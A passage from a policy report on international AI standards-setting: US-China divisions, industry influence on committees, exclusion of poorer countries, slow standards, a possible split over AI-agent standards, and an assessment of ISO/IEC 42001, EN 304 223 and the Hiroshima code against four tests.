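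The two efforts do not appear to be connected, and American policy would make a formal link difficult. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, describes its international work as a way to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It has also noted that the network's early consensus reflects much of its institute's work. The United States can therefore spread its methods through the network while rejecting global governance of AI.

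A modest connection is possible without China joining. An institute from each side could run the same test on the same downloadable model, publish the settings and compare scores. Neither would have to reveal a secret model or accept the other's view of what counts as safe. If the scores differed, the institutes would at least learn whether they disagreed about the model or only about how to test it.

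### Companies, poorer states and speed

Critics of standards bodies complain that companies dominate the committees. Sending an expert to meetings for three years is expensive, and a company has good reason to pay if the result might favour methods it already uses. But companies know how the systems work, and a standard written without them might be impossible to follow. The national bodies have the final vote, but many rely on the same company experts for advice. Public money for academics and consumer groups to attend would be a better safeguard than the national vote.

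Poorer countries have a related complaint. Bangladesh told the UN Dialogue that standards should not be "developed by a few and applied to many". Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora said that in 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. She argued that the countries with the most computing power have more influence over which risks testers measure and which benchmarks they accept.

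Leaving out much of the world can distort tests. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, told the Dialogue that the global majority had often made up less than 5 per cent of a benchmark, even one that experts considered a gold standard. Developers therefore thought they were making progress when they were not. Kenya's membership of the testing network helps a little, as do joint tests in several languages. ISO gives every national member that joins a committee the same vote, but a country without experts can do little more than vote on what others have written.

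Standards also arrive late. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, partly because the European standards were not ready. Meanwhile, companies write their own. The head of Credal, an AI software company, told the Dialogue that the Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting AI systems to other software, had become the global de facto standard within 18 months. The protocol initially lacked the right rules for authorisation, which determine what an agent may do, and its developers had to add them later.

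The delay matters less for some standards than for others. ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention any particular model, so a company can apply it to next year's systems too. A list of specific attacks that a model must withstand might be out of date before the national bodies vote on it. It makes sense to put lasting duties, such as testing before release, in formal standards and leave the details of the tests to institutes that can revise them quickly.

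### A split over AI agents?

Experts at the July forum thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. An agent that books a flight or moves money has to prove to other companies' systems who sent it and what it may do. If the two countries used different methods, an agent from one might not work with services in the other, and other governments might have to choose between the two methods.

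Telecoms offer precedents for disputes over standards. In 2003 China ordered that wireless devices sold there use its own security standard, WAPI. It suspended the order the next year after American objections, and in 2006 the members of ISO and the IEC rejected WAPI in favour of a rival standard for Wi-Fi. From 2019 the Chinese company Huawei and its partners promoted a new design for internet traffic at the ITU. Western governments opposed the design because they feared it would give states more control.

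American and Chinese companies wrote the 5G standard together because both wanted to sell phones and equipment everywhere. Developers of AI agents have a similar reason to cooperate, and researchers have already started. A speaker from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, told the Dialogue that 100 experts meeting in Singapore in May had identified ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Workable tools exist for applying some of these principles, such as giving an agent a traceable identity and only the access it needs. How to govern many agents acting together is still a research question.

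### The four tests

The procedural test for consensus does not work well for standards. ISO/IEC rules allow a standard to be adopted over objections, so the adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 does not show consensus in the UN sense. Only willing supporters endorsed the security guidelines and the Hiroshima code, and outsiders had no chance to block them.

The ISO and IEC committee includes both critical states, the United States and China, but has fewer members than the minimum of about 65 countries. The Hiroshima code has the widest support. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) counts 66 countries and regional bodies as supporters, just above the minimum, and Japan put the number at about 70 in July. The supporters include the United States but not China, and the G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their June 2026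 summit texts. China is also absent from the 18 countries behind the security guidelines and the ten members of the testing network, while the United States belongs to both groups.

EN 304 223 is among the most precise texts on AI, since an outsider can check whether a developer has published a model's fingerprint or a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 42001 is precise about procedures but lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. The public can see whether a company has filed a report under the Hiroshima process but cannot tell whether the report is true.

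As of December 2026, leading developers have submitted to outside audits to get ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but there is no good evidence that certified companies build safer AI. The testing institutes have changed their own practice by running tests together. EN 304 223 is less than a year old and has not yet had a measurable effect. The Hiroshima framework has produced reports but has not yet clearly changed how companies behave.
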